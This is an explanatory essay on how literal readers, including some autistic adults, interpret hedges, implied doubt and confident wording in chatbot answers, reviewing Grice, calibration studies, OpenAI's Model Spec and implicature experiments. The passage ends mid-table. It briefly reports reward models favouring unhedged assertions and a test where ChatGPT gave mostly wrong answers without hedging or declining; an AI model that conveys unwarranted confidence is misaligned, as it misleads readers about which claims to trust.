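# How literal-minded readers interpret hedges, implied meaning and confident wording in AI answers

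## Literal meaning, implied meaning and calibration

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes make false claims, and the wording of an answer is often a reader's only guide to which claims to rely on. Some of that guidance is explicit, as in "about 60% likely", but readers have to infer the rest from hedges (wording that weakens a claim, such as "might" or "probably"), the lack of hedges, or a confident tone. Some people, including some autistic people, tend to take only the literal meaning from a text. If they miss what other readers infer, they may trust the wrong claims.

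Take an invented case. Somebody asks a chatbot about visiting a small museum and gets this reply:

> The museum does not open on Mondays. On other days, last entry might be at 4 p.m. You may want to double-check this.

The words alone convey very little about confidence. The first sentence is about the museum and doesn't indicate how good the evidence is. The second presents 4 p.m. as a possibility, which a writer could truthfully do with strong evidence or almost none. The last is literally about what the reader may feel like doing, so a reader with no wish to double-check could accept it as true and get on the bus without checking.

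Most readers take away more than the literal meaning. They treat the Monday claim as firm, partly because it has no "might" and the claim next to it does. They read "might" as a sign of doubt about 4 p.m., and the closing line as advice that somebody would give only if the answer could be wrong. But they still have to guess what "this" covers. If it covers the whole reply, the Monday claim is less firm than it looked.

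### What is said and what is implicated

The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study this gap systematically. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) describes a man who asks how a mutual friend is doing in a new job at a bank and is told that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but may have meant that the friend is the type to give in to temptation. Grice coined the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer works out by assuming the speaker is cooperative.

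Grice called that assumption the Cooperative Principle. Roughly, people fit what they contribute to the purpose of the conversation. Four groups of maxims fill it in:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
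- **Manner:** be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, and being brief and orderly.

Hedges resemble another of Grice's examples, in which two people are planning a trip through France. One hopes to visit a friend and asks where the friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague for planning a route, so it gives less information than Quantity requires. The most likely explanation is that the speaker lacks the evidence to name a town, and naming one anyway would violate Quality. The speaker therefore implicates that they don't know which town it is. "Last entry might be at 4 p.m." works in much the same way. A visitor needs a time, and a writer with good evidence would have given it without "might", so the evidence is probably weak.

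That inference takes more than knowing what "might" means. Grice has the hearer combine the meaning of the words with the maxims, the context and general background knowledge, and assume that both parties share all of it. With a chatbot, the first thing that can give way is the presumption of cooperation. Someone who regards the closing line as boilerplate, attached to every answer whatever its quality, has a decent reason to infer nothing from it. (Whether a language model has beliefs or intentions at all is a separate dispute. What its wording "implies" is here simply what a reader would infer if a person had written it.)

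Grice's definition of conversational implicature also requires the speaker to think that the hearer can work out what is implied. By that definition, a writer who knows that a particular reader will not infer doubt from "might" has not implicated doubt to that reader.

Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, which helps to separate what a sentence implies from what it states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* uses the example "Some athletes smoke", which normally suggests that not all of them do. If the speaker adds "Indeed, all do", the suggestion disappears but the first sentence stays true. The same applies to guarded wording. Someone who describes seeing a red object in a roundabout way seems to hint at doubt, but can add that they meant none, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* explains. Context can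 also cancel an implicature without any extra words. This separation creates a problem for AI honesty, because an answer can be true while what it implies is false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many critics have found that for every implicature Grice's theory seems to predict correctly, it predicts others that speakers do not mean. To know which inference to draw, then, a reader needs both the maxims and a knowledge of what people customarily mean by a phrase. A reader who misses the hint in "you may want to double-check" may have reasoned well but not known what people usually mean by it.

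### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of claims that prove true. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, defines it numerically: if a model gives its answers a confidence of 0.45, on average 45 out of 100 of them should be correct. The model may state its confidence, or a reader may infer it from the wording.

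Suppose a model makes 100 claims about museums. It states 60 of them plainly, and 54 of those are true. It uses "might" in the other 40, and 20 of those are true. A reader who assumes the plain claims have a 90% chance of being true and the "might" claims a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated on these claims, even though the model never mentioned a percentage.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) distinguish three kinds of confidence: a model's internal confidence, measured partly from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers; the confidence it puts into words; and the confidence people perceive in those words. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities were the best calibrated. Confidence that the models stated as a number was the worst calibrated, behind even their verbal hedges. Readers don't have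 to infer how confident a model is when it states a number, but the number can still be wrong.

### From stated to implied confidence

The signals in an AI answer can be put in order by how much they leave to the reader.

| Signal | What the words state | What the reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| "It is about 60% likely that last entry is at 4 p.m." | How likely the claim is | Nothing further |
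| "I'm not sure, but last entry is at 4 p.m." | That there is doubt | How much doubt |
| "It might be at 4 p.m." or "I think it's at 4 p.m." | A possibility, or a belief | That there is doubt, and how much |
| A hedge on one claim, none on its neighbours | A possibility or belief about one claim | That the neighbours are more reliable |
| "Last entry is at 4 p.m." | The claim itself | That there is good evidence for it |
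| Fine detail, or an assured tone | Nothing about confidence | All of it |

By Grice's test, doubt is part of the literal meaning of "I'm not sure" but not of "I think". "I'm not sure it's at four, and I'm sure it is" is a contradiction, while "I think it's at four, in fact I know it is" is coherent. Bianchi (2013) explains in *Implicating* that an older school of philosophers held that "I believe that p" is appropriate only when the speaker does not know that p, since otherwise the speaker would have said "p" or "I know that p". Grice accepted that such sentences can be inappropriate, but attributed this to general principles of conversation rather than the meaning of the words. On his view, the doubt in "I think" is implied, however automatic it feels to most people.

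A plain assertion, one with neither a hedge nor an explicit claim of certainty, suggests confidence because, under the Quality maxim, people are not supposed to assert things without adequate evidence. "Last entry is at four, though I have very little to go on" sounds odd, but both halves can be true. Precise detail suggests confidence for a similar reason. An example in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, concerns the number of large animal species lost in the last ice age. It accepts "over 100" or "100-150" as an answer and marks "127 species" as a violation. The second answer doesn't express certainty in words, but the exact figure makes it look as though somebody counted.

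Tone is the hardest signal to classify because confident wording can both state certainty and imply it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested texts with a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Its markers of confidence included "definitely", which states certainty, and "clear" and "obvious", which convey it more through the writer's attitude. Grice observed that emphasis can also create doubt, since a hearer may suspect that a matter is controversial when a speaker volunteers that it is certain and goes on to list the evidence.

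A literal reader understands everything in the middle column of the table but may miss what is in the right-hand column. That column contains almost nothing for a percentage, but the entire signal for a plain assertion.

### The argument in four premises

The case that AI answers leave literal readers worse off runs as follows.

1. Models convey much of their confidence by implication.
2. Some readers do not draw the intended inferences.
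3. Those readers therefore form worse-calibrated beliefs.
4. Honesty training that checks only whether sentences are true, or only how a typical reader takes them, misses this harm.

Premise 1 has the most direct support, because a leading developer wrote the practice down. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, models should by default express uncertainty in conversational language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. For a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, the Model Spec suggests "I think", "I believe" and "It might be". One approved sample answer is a poem that has to meet a strict syllable count. The document labels the uncertainty high, but the answer's only warning is that the user "may want to double check". However, the Model Spec also suggests "I'm not sure" and asks for more explicit wording when the stakes are high. OpenAI's *Model Release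 Notes* (2026) record an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October text is therefore good evidence of what one company wanted in late 2025, but not of how every model now in use behaves.

Training has pushed in the same direction. Ulmer and colleagues report a finding that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, scored plain statements above statements with words of certainty added, and gave negative scores to statements with weakening words. A model that learns from such scores will drift towards plain assertion, which leaves the reader to infer the level of confidence. The survey also describes a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, which asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its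 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 59% of its responses were both wrong and unhedged. Current models are far more capable, so those figures should not be read as today's error rates, but they show how much can depend on how a reader interprets a missing hedge.

The evidence for Premise 2 is the least direct. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how autistic readers interpret hedges in AI answers. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists difficulty with "understanding what is not explicitly stated" among the features of autism. But Geurts, Kissine and van Tiel (2019), in *Pragmatic reasoning in autism*, warn against generalising from that. Working out what someone means takes several separate skills, from deciding whom "he" refers to, to spotting irony. Autistic people do not find all of these skills equally hard, and some of the skills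 seem unaffected. A person can take idioms literally and still recognise the doubt in "I think", so trouble with metaphor or sarcasm would not establish the premise for hedges.

Premise 3 does not follow from the first two alone. In the example of the 100 museum claims, a reader who ignores "might" and gives every claim a 90% chance of being true would expect 36 of the 40 "might" claims to be true, but only 20 are. Across all 100 claims, this reader's confidence is 90% and the true share is 74%, a calibration error of 16 percentage points. Another reader might also ignore the hedges but have learned from experience that chatbots are right about three times in four, and so give every claim a 74% chance. This reader's overall calibration is perfect, but they cannot tell the reliable claims from the shaky ones, which is a real loss that a calibration score does not measure. Whether the premise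 holds therefore depends on what literal readers believe about a claim when they don't infer doubt from its hedge, which experiments would need to test.

Whether a reader loses anything by ignoring a hedge also depends on why the hedge is there. People hedge to be polite as well as to signal doubt, as when "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" softens a criticism, and models do the same. When Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different role-plays, the models' expressions of uncertainty varied widely with the setting. Models playing a citizen who addresses a monarch almost always expressed some uncertainty. If a "might" reflects politeness rather than weak evidence, a reader who ignores it loses nothing, and may judge the answer more accurately than a reader who takes it as a sign of doubt.

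Premise 4 is about what developers measure. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) says that AI research commonly equates honesty with saying what one believes, and argues that the same words can be honest towards one listener and dishonest towards another. The museum reply would pass a sentence-by-sentence truth check as long as 4 p.m. was a real possibility. OpenAI's document ranks a wrong answer with a hedge above a wrong answer given confidently. The hedged answer ranks higher because the hedge warns the reader, so the two outcomes are the same for a reader who is unaffected by the hedge.

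Checking how people in general interpret a sentence helps only in part. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to rate the confidence a sentence expresses from 0 to 100. Under its instructions, a sentence should score near 100 if it has no hedge or gives a short, decisive answer. The prompt also includes sample phrases with the average and spread of human annotators' ratings. Such an average is a fair description of the group, but any particular reader may be far from it. Terranova and colleagues had people set lower and upper bounds on how confident each expression sounded, then removed annotators who failed attention checks, for instance by setting the upper bound above 60% for an expression of low certainty. This is reasonable quality control, and it removed nobody in English. But someone who reads "might" strictly, as compatible with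 anything up to certainty, would have reason to set the upper bound at 100% and would fail the check despite paying attention.

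## What literal reading is and how often autistic adults read literally

Literal reading means taking from a text only what its words explicitly say. Some people read this way because they miss the implied meaning. Others notice it but doubt that the writer meant it, or decline to act on something nobody said. They may all get the same score on a comprehension test, but they would need different things from a chatbot.

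Clinical descriptions of autism don't help much to distinguish these readers. *Contextual inferences and conversation profiles* (Castroviejo, Vicente and colleagues, 2024) points out that psychologists use "pragmatics" very broadly, to cover behaviors such as turn-taking in conversation and where a person looks.

### Four things that look like literal reading

Readers might do any of the following with the last line of the invented museum reply, "You may want to double-check this."

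| What the reader does | With "You may want to double-check this" | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not derive the implied meaning | Takes it as a remark about what they may feel like doing | They miss the warning even when a question offers it as one of the answers |
| Derives a different meaning | Decides that the museum must change its hours a lot | They give a definite answer, but not the usual one |
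| Derives the usual meaning but doubts it | Suspects a warning, but isn't sure the writer meant one | They find the warning if they have to choose, but with low confidence |
| Prefers explicit speech | Understands the warning and wishes it said "I'm not sure" | They do well on the test, but choose the explicit wording when offered both |

A reader who misses the hint is the most likely to get on the bus without checking, while one who doubts the hint has still picked up part of the warning. A reader who prefers explicit speech may judge the answer's reliability correctly and just find the wording annoying, though a strong preference could also lead them to ignore hints on principle. A reader who infers a different meaning isn't reading literally, but a test that marks answers only as right or wrong will group them with literal readers.

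Much of the older research doesn't show whether autistic people prefer literal meanings, according to *Accounting for the preference for literal meanings in ASC* (2023), a critical review of explanations for literal interpretation in autism ("ASC" stands for autism spectrum conditions). In one of its examples, a 2005 study by Norbury, children read that the heating had been on all night and the room was very warm. They then chose whether the room was an oven, a blanket, a grill or a spice. None of the options is a literal description, so a wrong choice shows trouble with metaphor but not a preference for literal meaning. A child who does prefer literal meanings may still choose correctly by working out the answer in an unusual way.

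Reaction times can show more directly how a listener processes language. In an experiment described in the review, Walenski and Love (2017) played children idioms that also make sense literally, then timed their responses to words related to each meaning. After hearing an idiom, autistic children responded faster only to words related to its literal meaning. Typically developing children did not show this literal bias. This is good evidence of literal processing, but it concerns children and idioms. People generally have to memorise what an idiom means, whereas they can often work out the doubt a hedge expresses.

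### The Implicature Comprehension Test

The most useful evidence on autistic adults comes from *If you catch my drift* (Wilson and Bishop, 2019), which set out to measure how well people understand implied meaning without also testing their vocabulary and grammar. In its Implicature Comprehension Test, participants watch cartoon clips of about eight seconds in which two characters speak one short line each. They then have five seconds to answer a question with "yes", "no" or "don't know". In one clip, a character asks whether the other could hear what the police said, and the other replies, "There were lots of trains going past." Participants are asked whether the second character heard the police, and the expected answer is "no".

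Her reply doesn't settle the matter, so a strictly literal listener should choose "don't know". A listener who answers "yes" has also gone beyond the words, but by making an unusual inference, so the three options help separate literal answers from unusual inferences. Wilson and Bishop also included ten clips in which "don't know" was correct, so that participants wouldn't assume it was always a mistake. In one, a character asked whether the police spoke to anyone else replies, "I wasn't watching them much."

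Wilson and Bishop (2020), in *Second guessing yourself all the time about what they really mean…*, compared 66 autistic adults with 118 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults were over five times as likely to choose "don't know" and over twice as likely to choose the unusual answer, after allowing for differences in core language ability. Wilson and Bishop's *Registered report* (2020), the published plan for their next study, gives the ratios for the same groups as 6.19 for "don't know" (95% confidence interval 3.63 to 10.39) and 2.56 for the unusual answer (1.76 to 3.77). The interval for "don't know" is wide, so that ratio is imprecise.

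Both ratios are relative to the expected answer, which makes them easy to misread. As a made-up example, suppose non-autistic adults chose "don't know" once for every 20 expected answers. A ratio of 6.19 would then mean autistic adults chose it about six times for every 20 expected answers. They would still have given the expected answer about three times as often as the literal "don't know".

*Judging meaning* (Wilson and Bishop, 2020) reports raw scores on 36 clips with an implied meaning. Autistic adults gave the expected answer to 22.3 clips on average, and non-autistic adults to 28.9. Autistic adults therefore gave a different answer about 14 times, and non-autistic adults about seven times. The gap was 1.25 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. On ten control clips with more explicit replies, the averages were 9.2 and 9.6, so the format itself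 caused little trouble.

Wilson and Bishop also tried a version of the test with no "don't know" option, where guessing would have been right half the time. They describe autistic participants' accuracy as high on clips for which those participants had previously chosen "don't know". They concluded that many of the "don't know" answers reflected a preference for certainty and explicit communication, not an inability to find the implied meaning.

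The same people might not pick up the hints in an AI answer, because nothing requires them to choose between "the writer is sure" and "the writer has doubts". They can leave an implied meaning alone, so the version with "don't know" is closer to ordinary reading. Someone who could work out the doubt behind "might" when pressed may not do so when reading on their own.

### A second study, with a confidence scale

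If autistic adults find the implied meaning but don't trust it, their confidence should be low even when their answers are right. Wilson and Bishop (2022), in *Stage 2 registered report*, tested this with 102 autistic adults and a control group of 109. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results.

The new test had 40 clips, each with an implied meaning, and participants could answer "yes", "maybe yes", "maybe no" or "no". An answer counted as accurate if its "yes" or "no" was correct, with or without "maybe", and as confident if it did not include "maybe". Participants also used this scale to judge whether 50 sentences were grammatical.

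| Average score | Autistic adults | Control group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning, accurate answers (of 40) | 35.75 | 37.27 | −0.46 |
| Implied meaning, confident answers (of 40) | 18.69 | 22.77 | −0.43 |
| Grammar, accurate answers (of 50) | 43.64 | 43.34 | 0.06 |
| Grammar, confident answers (of 50) | 46.17 | 46.59 | −0.10 |

Wilson and Bishop's main prediction was that autistic adults and controls would differ much more in confidence than in accuracy, with a d of about 1.10 against 0.70. But both differences were modest and about the same size, and the test of the predicted pattern was not significant (p = 0.235). The controls were often unsure too, giving a firm "yes" or "no" to only 57% of the clips, compared with 47% for the autistic adults.

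The gap in accuracy had also shrunk, from between six and seven clips in 36 to one and a half in 40, probably because the new scale didn't allow a literal answer. Someone who thought that the trains didn't settle the question still had to lean towards "yes" or "no". The accuracy score therefore measures whether people can find an implied meaning when they have to, but not how often they would look for one unprompted. Most of the autistic adults could nearly always find it. The two studies also recruited different people, which may explain part of the difference.

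The confidence scores are harder to explain. If "don't know" in the original test had meant "I can see what she probably means, but I'm not sure", autistic adults should have shown the same uncertainty in the new test by answering "maybe" far more often. They gave only about four more "maybe" answers in 40. People who chose "don't know" may have declined to infer an answer because the character hadn't said whether she heard the police. The scores can't confirm this, but they count against the idea that autistic listeners generally find the usual meaning and then doubt it much more than other people do.

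The typical autistic participant gave only one or two more unusual answers than the typical control, but a small number of autistic participants had much lower accuracy scores than the averages suggest. Wilson and Bishop stress that these low scorers do not represent the average autistic person. A chatbot that relies on hints may still disadvantage the low scorers most.

Wilson and Bishop were more successful in predicting a link with intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find uncertain situations and information distressing. Participants rated how well 12 statements described them, such as "When I am uncertain, I can't function very well." The autistic group averaged 33 points out of 60 and the controls 22. Wilson and Bishop note that the trait may be a sensible response to past mishaps in confusing situations, and they don't mean the term as a criticism.

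Across the whole sample, people with higher intolerance of uncertainty tended to be slightly less accurate about implied meaning (a correlation of −0.24) and slightly less confident (−0.25). These links are weak, each accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Part of each link also arises because the autistic group scored higher on the questionnaire and lower on the test. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that these group differences would produce a correlation of about −0.1 even if the trait made no difference within any group. Even a reader who hates uncertainty may understand the word "might" perfectly.

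### Replies that state their uncertainty

The 2022 study also included 16 clips with more explicit replies, which are closer to the hedges in AI answers. In one, a character asks, "Will we get there by seven?" and the other says, "Mmm, yes maybe, I think we're near." The correct answer is "maybe yes". Each of the four possible answers was correct for four clips, so eight clips tested whether listeners noticed doubt that the speaker had expressed in words.

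The published paper does not report how the autistic and control groups scored on these clips. In PeerJ's *Review History*, a reviewer asks what the clips were for and how Wilson and Bishop analysed them. The paper's methods partly answer this by explaining that the clips helped to screen out people who hadn't understood or engaged with the task. Wilson and Bishop removed anyone with an extremely low score on either the clips or the grammar test, which excluded two autistic adults and five controls.

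Very few autistic adults did extremely badly on stated uncertainty. But the screening could easily have missed people who read hedges literally, because someone who heard every "yes maybe" as a plain "yes" could still have got the eight firm replies right and might have passed. Wilson and Bishop have put data from the study online. If the files include answers to these clips, comparing the two groups on the eight uncertain replies would be an easy and informative test.

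The other clips resemble some signals in AI answers more than others. "There were lots of trains going past" implies something about the police only because of the question before it. Wilson and Bishop contrast this with meanings that a word implies in almost any context, as "some" tends to suggest "not all". The doubt in "I think" is closer to that second type, so a person could learn that the phrase signals doubt. The contrast between a hedged claim and an unhedged one next to it depends on context, as the remark about the trains does, and may be easier to miss.

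"You may want to double-check" is different again, because it is a conventional way of giving advice. The nearest evidence concerns indirect requests. *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts* describes earlier research with mixed results. Paul and Cohen found that autistic participants coped well with simple requests such as "Can you colour this circle blue?" but had trouble with "I'll be sad unless you colour this circle blue", a type of request that also confuses non-autistic adults. Ozonoff and Miller used stories that ended in a sentence that could be either a question or a request, depending on the context. Autistic participants chose fewer correct endings overall, and significantly fewer of the correct endings that treated the sentence as a plain question, which is the opposite of what a literal bias should produce.

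Unlike chatbot users, participants in Wilson and Bishop's studies were also judging a conversation between other people. Another PeerJ reviewer notes that nearly all experiments on autism and implied meaning share this limitation. The participants listened to each line under time pressure, whereas someone using a chatbot can reread the answer or ask what it meant.

### Why some people read literally

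In Grice's theory, hearers work out what a speaker must think or intend. So one long-standing explanation for literal reading is difficulty reasoning about other people's minds, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In 1993, Happé found that autistic people who did better on theory-of-mind tests tended to understand metaphor and irony better. But even the autistic participants who passed all those tests did worse than typical adults on some kinds of non-literal story.

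Wilson and Bishop's own results fit this explanation poorly. In *Judging meaning*, participants described animations in which two triangles seem to try to influence each other's thoughts or feelings. If theory of mind were the main problem, the autistic adults should have found this especially difficult. Their average was only 0.24 standard deviations lower than the non-autistic adults', about the same as the gap of 0.23 for animations in which the triangles chased each other or interacted physically. Neither gap was statistically clear, and both were much smaller than the gap of 1.25 for implied meaning.

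People may be able to work out some implied meanings without thinking about the speaker's mind. In an example from Jary, somebody says "I'm thirsty" and is told where the bathroom is. They can work out that there is water to drink there from general knowledge about bathrooms. Similarly, a reader could learn from experience that claims with "might" are often wrong, without considering why the writer chose the word.

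Language ability is another possible explanation. Norbury found that children with language impairments had trouble with metaphors whether or not they were autistic, and suggested that these children lacked the knowledge needed to see the comparison. Weak language skills can't explain the results for Wilson and Bishop's autistic adults, who had better vocabularies than the non-autistic group and no clear difference in grammar. Two meta-analyses by Morsanyi and colleagues, which Wilson and Bishop cite, also found differences in understanding metaphors, proverbs and idioms between autistic and non-autistic people with similar verbal ability. Language could still matter a great deal for autistic people with language impairments, but Wilson and Bishop's samples included very few of them.

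To explain part of the gap, Wilson and Bishop favour the idea that autistic people are less inclined to combine pieces of information into an overall meaning. In their data, scores on tests of social understanding correlated with scores on tests of grammar and of following a story, which suggested a general difference in handling new material. This explanation fits less well with two eye-movement studies, cited in *Accounting for the preference for literal meanings in ASC*, which suggest that autistic people use context perfectly well in short stretches of language. If the difficulty appears only in longer passages, "might" should be easy enough to interpret, but working out which of several claims a closing "double-check this" applies to could be harder.

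The review's own explanation is that literal readers are strict about linguistic conventions. Some of the support comes from non-autistic children. Falkum, Recasens and Clark (2017) showed children two men, one with a large moustache, and said, "The moustache sits down first." Five-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to choose a picture of a moustache sitting by itself, despite being more advanced in language and reasoning. In a later Norwegian study, eye-tracking showed that five-year-olds registered the non-literal meaning before choosing the literal picture, so they seem to have rejected the intended meaning rather than missed it.

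Children of about five are often strict about rules, as are many autistic people, and the review proposes that both groups may apply this strictness to the meanings of words. The analogy is plausible, but the review cites no experiment that tests it directly in autistic people. If it is right, familiar hedges may cause little trouble, because literal readers, as the review defines them, stick to conventional meanings, and "you may want to double-check" arguably has the conventional meaning "this may be wrong". A reader who had learned that convention might even apply it too strictly and take boilerplate at the end of every answer as a real warning.

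Some autistic adults say they want people to be more explicit. Drexel University's *‘Too Much Going On’* describes a review of 362 first-hand accounts from the forum WrongPlanet.net. The University of Portsmouth's *Too much going on* quotes one writer who wished that people would "not leave so much unspoken". However, the researchers had selected posts about non-verbal communication, such as eye contact and tone of voice, and people who post about communication problems may not be typical. The accounts are better evidence that the preference exists than of how common it is or whether it affects what people understand.

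Milton's "double empathy problem" (2012) attributes misunderstandings to a mismatch between people who experience the world differently, whereas the explanations so far all locate the problem in the autistic person. *Theory of autistic mind* cites several studies in which non-autistic people struggled to infer what autistic people were thinking or feeling, and others in which autistic people understood each other well. On this view, the expected answers in Wilson and Bishop's test may just reflect the habits of the majority. Wilson and Bishop themselves call the other answers "non-normative" and put "inaccurate" in quotation marks.

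Studies of social interaction support the mismatch account well, but they do not show that autistic people would find a remark like the one about the trains easier to interpret from an autistic speaker. Researchers could test this by having autistic and non-autistic people write the replies and seeing whether the gap changes. If it did, the same might be true of hedges, and a model that hedged the way most people do would then suit most people better than autistic readers.

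For the adults in these studies, the evidence is strongest against theory of mind or language ability as a complete explanation. It doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, and more than one may be. In *Judging meaning*, the general difference in handling new material explained only part of the gap on implied meaning, so something more specific to that test was also involved.

### Variation among autistic people

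None of these studies estimates what percentage of autistic adults read literally, and the scores don't clearly separate literal readers from everyone else. On the original test, autistic adults scored from 10 to 35 out of 36, and non-autistic adults from 8 to 36. Wilson and Bishop report that the test had 76% sensitivity and specificity, so a cut-off score would misclassify about a quarter of each group. A chatbot that switched to explicit wording only for users who said they were autistic would therefore miss some people who needed it and use it for others who didn't.

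Results may also differ by gender. Autistic women tended to do better than autistic men on the wider set of communication tests in *Judging meaning*, but the result was exploratory and only just significant (p = 0.049). The 2022 study found no effect of gender on accuracy or confidence about implied meaning.

It can also be hard for an observer to tell who has difficulty. In *Judging meaning*, researchers rated autistic participants' communication in person, and participants reported their own everyday difficulties. Both measures were moderately related to the communication tests but not to each other. Someone who seems to communicate fluently may still have frequent misunderstandings. The Oxford thesis *Pragmatic understanding*, which presents the same test, suggests that communication difficulties in autism depend on how structured and uncertain a situation is. A chatbot conversation has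 no facial expressions to interpret and leaves time to think, so a person might do better there than in a live conversation.

The samples were also unrepresentative. Nearly three-quarters of the autistic adults in the 2022 study had a degree or were studying for one, and about half were women, although men receive the diagnosis about three times as often as women. Everyone had to be fluent in English and able to complete the tests online. Wilson and Bishop warn that the results may not apply to autistic people with learning disabilities, who may have more general difficulties with language.

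### Other readers who may miss implied meanings

Difficulty with reading does not necessarily make a person a literal reader. The 2022 study included 49 adults who reported dyslexia or other reading difficulties. They averaged 37.0 out of 40 on implied meaning, almost the same as the controls, and were slightly more confident. They did slightly worse than the controls on grammar, while the autistic group showed no difference from the controls. But the clips were spoken, so the results don't show whether people with dyslexia would miss a hedge because of the effort of reading a long written answer.

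Developmental language disorder is a condition in which people have lasting difficulty with language. Norbury found that children with the disorder often struggle with metaphors and idioms, but that doesn't mean they prefer the literal meaning. In Walenski and Love's experiment, they responded to idioms like typically developing children did, even though their vocabulary and grammar were on average weaker than those of the autistic children. A simpler sentence might help people with the disorder more than a more explicit one. For example, "It might be 4 p.m." could be easier to understand than a long, precise explanation of why the time is uncertain.

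Second-language readers can also have trouble with figurative language, though the review mentions them only in passing. Their difficulty may come from gaps in their English, so they could miss the warning in the museum reply but immediately spot the same hint in their first language.

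## How readers infer a speaker's uncertainty from a weak word

Many hedges suggest doubt because the writer could have used a stronger word, such as "is" instead of "might". Linguists have studied this kind of inference mostly through the word "some", as have researchers who tested it in autistic people. Autistic people generally do better with "some" than with remarks like the one about the trains. But most of these experiments tested a slightly different inference from the one readers make when they notice a writer's doubt.

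### From "some" to "not all"

"Some of the students passed the exam" is literally true even if all of them passed, but most people take it to mean that not all of them did. This is a scalar implicature, an inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. Hochstein, Bale and Barner (2017), in *Scalar implicature in absence of epistemic reasoning?*, explain how a listener could derive it on Grice's theory:

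1. Work out the literal meaning: at least some students passed, and possibly all.
2. Think of a stronger sentence that the speaker could have used: "All of the students passed the exam."
3. Conclude that the speaker doesn't believe the stronger sentence, because a cooperative speaker who believed it would have said it.
4. If the speaker is well informed, conclude that they believe the stronger sentence is false. Not all of the students passed.

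If B stands for "the speaker believes that" and p for the stronger sentence, step 3 gives ¬B(p) and step 4 gives B(¬p). These are easy to confuse, but somebody who hasn't looked outside believes neither that it is raining nor that it is dry. Linguists call moving from step 3 to step 4 the epistemic step, because it depends on what the speaker knows. A teacher who has marked every exam knows whether everyone passed, so a listener can go on to step 4. Someone who has talked to only a few students, all of whom passed, might use the same sentence because they know nothing about the rest. A listener who knows this should stop at step 3.

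Some sentences should always lead a listener to infer that the speaker is uncertain. Suppose somebody says, "Billy ate pizza or pasta for lunch." They presumably don't firmly believe that he ate pizza, or they would have said so. But they can't believe that he didn't, or they would have said that he ate pasta. The same reasoning applies to the pasta, so the speaker must not know which he ate. Hochstein and colleagues call this an ignorance implicature.

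"Last entry might be at 4 p.m." works like the sentence about Billy. In step 3, the reader infers that the writer probably wasn't in a position to say that last entry *is* at 4 p.m., since they didn't say so. The reader would be wrong to go on to step 4 and infer that the writer believes last entry is at some other time, because a writer who believed that wouldn't say it might be at 4.

A reader therefore needs step 3 but not step 4 to be well calibrated about a hedged claim. Step 3 lowers the reader's confidence that 4 p.m. is right, while step 4 would make the reader unjustifiably confident that it is wrong. Step 3 doesn't determine how far confidence should fall, which depends on the probability the reader attaches to "might".

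It is unclear whether people go through these steps. On the grammatical theory, a sentence with "some" can contain a silent element that means roughly "only", so "some" becomes "only some" without any thought about the speaker. Levinson proposes that people infer "not all" by default and withdraw it if the context rules it out. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* (2026) describes a continuing dispute between grammatical theories and those that give the speaker's knowledge a central role. A reader who gets from "some" to "not all" automatically may never consider what the writer knows, in which case tests of "not all" would reveal little about whether that reader notices a writer's doubt.

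### How autistic people interpret "some" and "or"

The first studies found no difference between autistic and non-autistic people. Pijnacker and colleagues (2009) asked adults whether sentences such as "Some sparrows are birds" and "Zebras have black or white stripes" were true. All sparrows are birds, so a literal reader should answer "true" to the first sentence, and a reader who infers "not all" should answer "false". Geurts and colleagues report that the autistic adults answered "false" as often as the others. Chevallier and colleagues (2010) showed adolescents pictures paired with sentences, such as a picture of a frog and a flower with the sentence "There is a frog or a flower." Autistic adolescents rejected such sentences as often as non-autistic ones, and about as quickly.

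Hochstein and colleagues point out a weakness in both studies. Participants judged isolated sentences, with no speaker whose knowledge they could consider. It is also unclear whether they were judging truth or phrasing, since a sentence like "Some sparrows are birds" is true but badly put.

Schaeken, Van Haeren and Bambini (2018), in *The Understanding of Scalar Implicatures in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, did find differences between autistic children and their peers. They tested 22 autistic children with an average age of ten, 22 typically developing children of similar age, and 22 other pupils from the autistic children's school who had similar IQs. Many in this last group had learning disorders such as dyslexia. In one story, an elephant pushes all the trucks, and an alien who is learning Dutch says that it pushed some of them. When the children had to agree or disagree with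 such statements, the autistic group agreed 47% of the time and each of the other groups 73%. Agreeing is the literal response, so the autistic children seemed less literal than the others. This evidence is shaky because the difference was significant in only one of the two statistical analyses.

The children then repeated the task with three possible responses.

| Response to "some" when "all" was true | Autistic children | Similar age | Similar IQ |
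|---|---|---|---|
| "I totally agree" | 12% | 9% | 18% |
| "I agree a bit" | 48% | 88% | 52% |
| "I totally disagree" | 40% | 3% | 30% |

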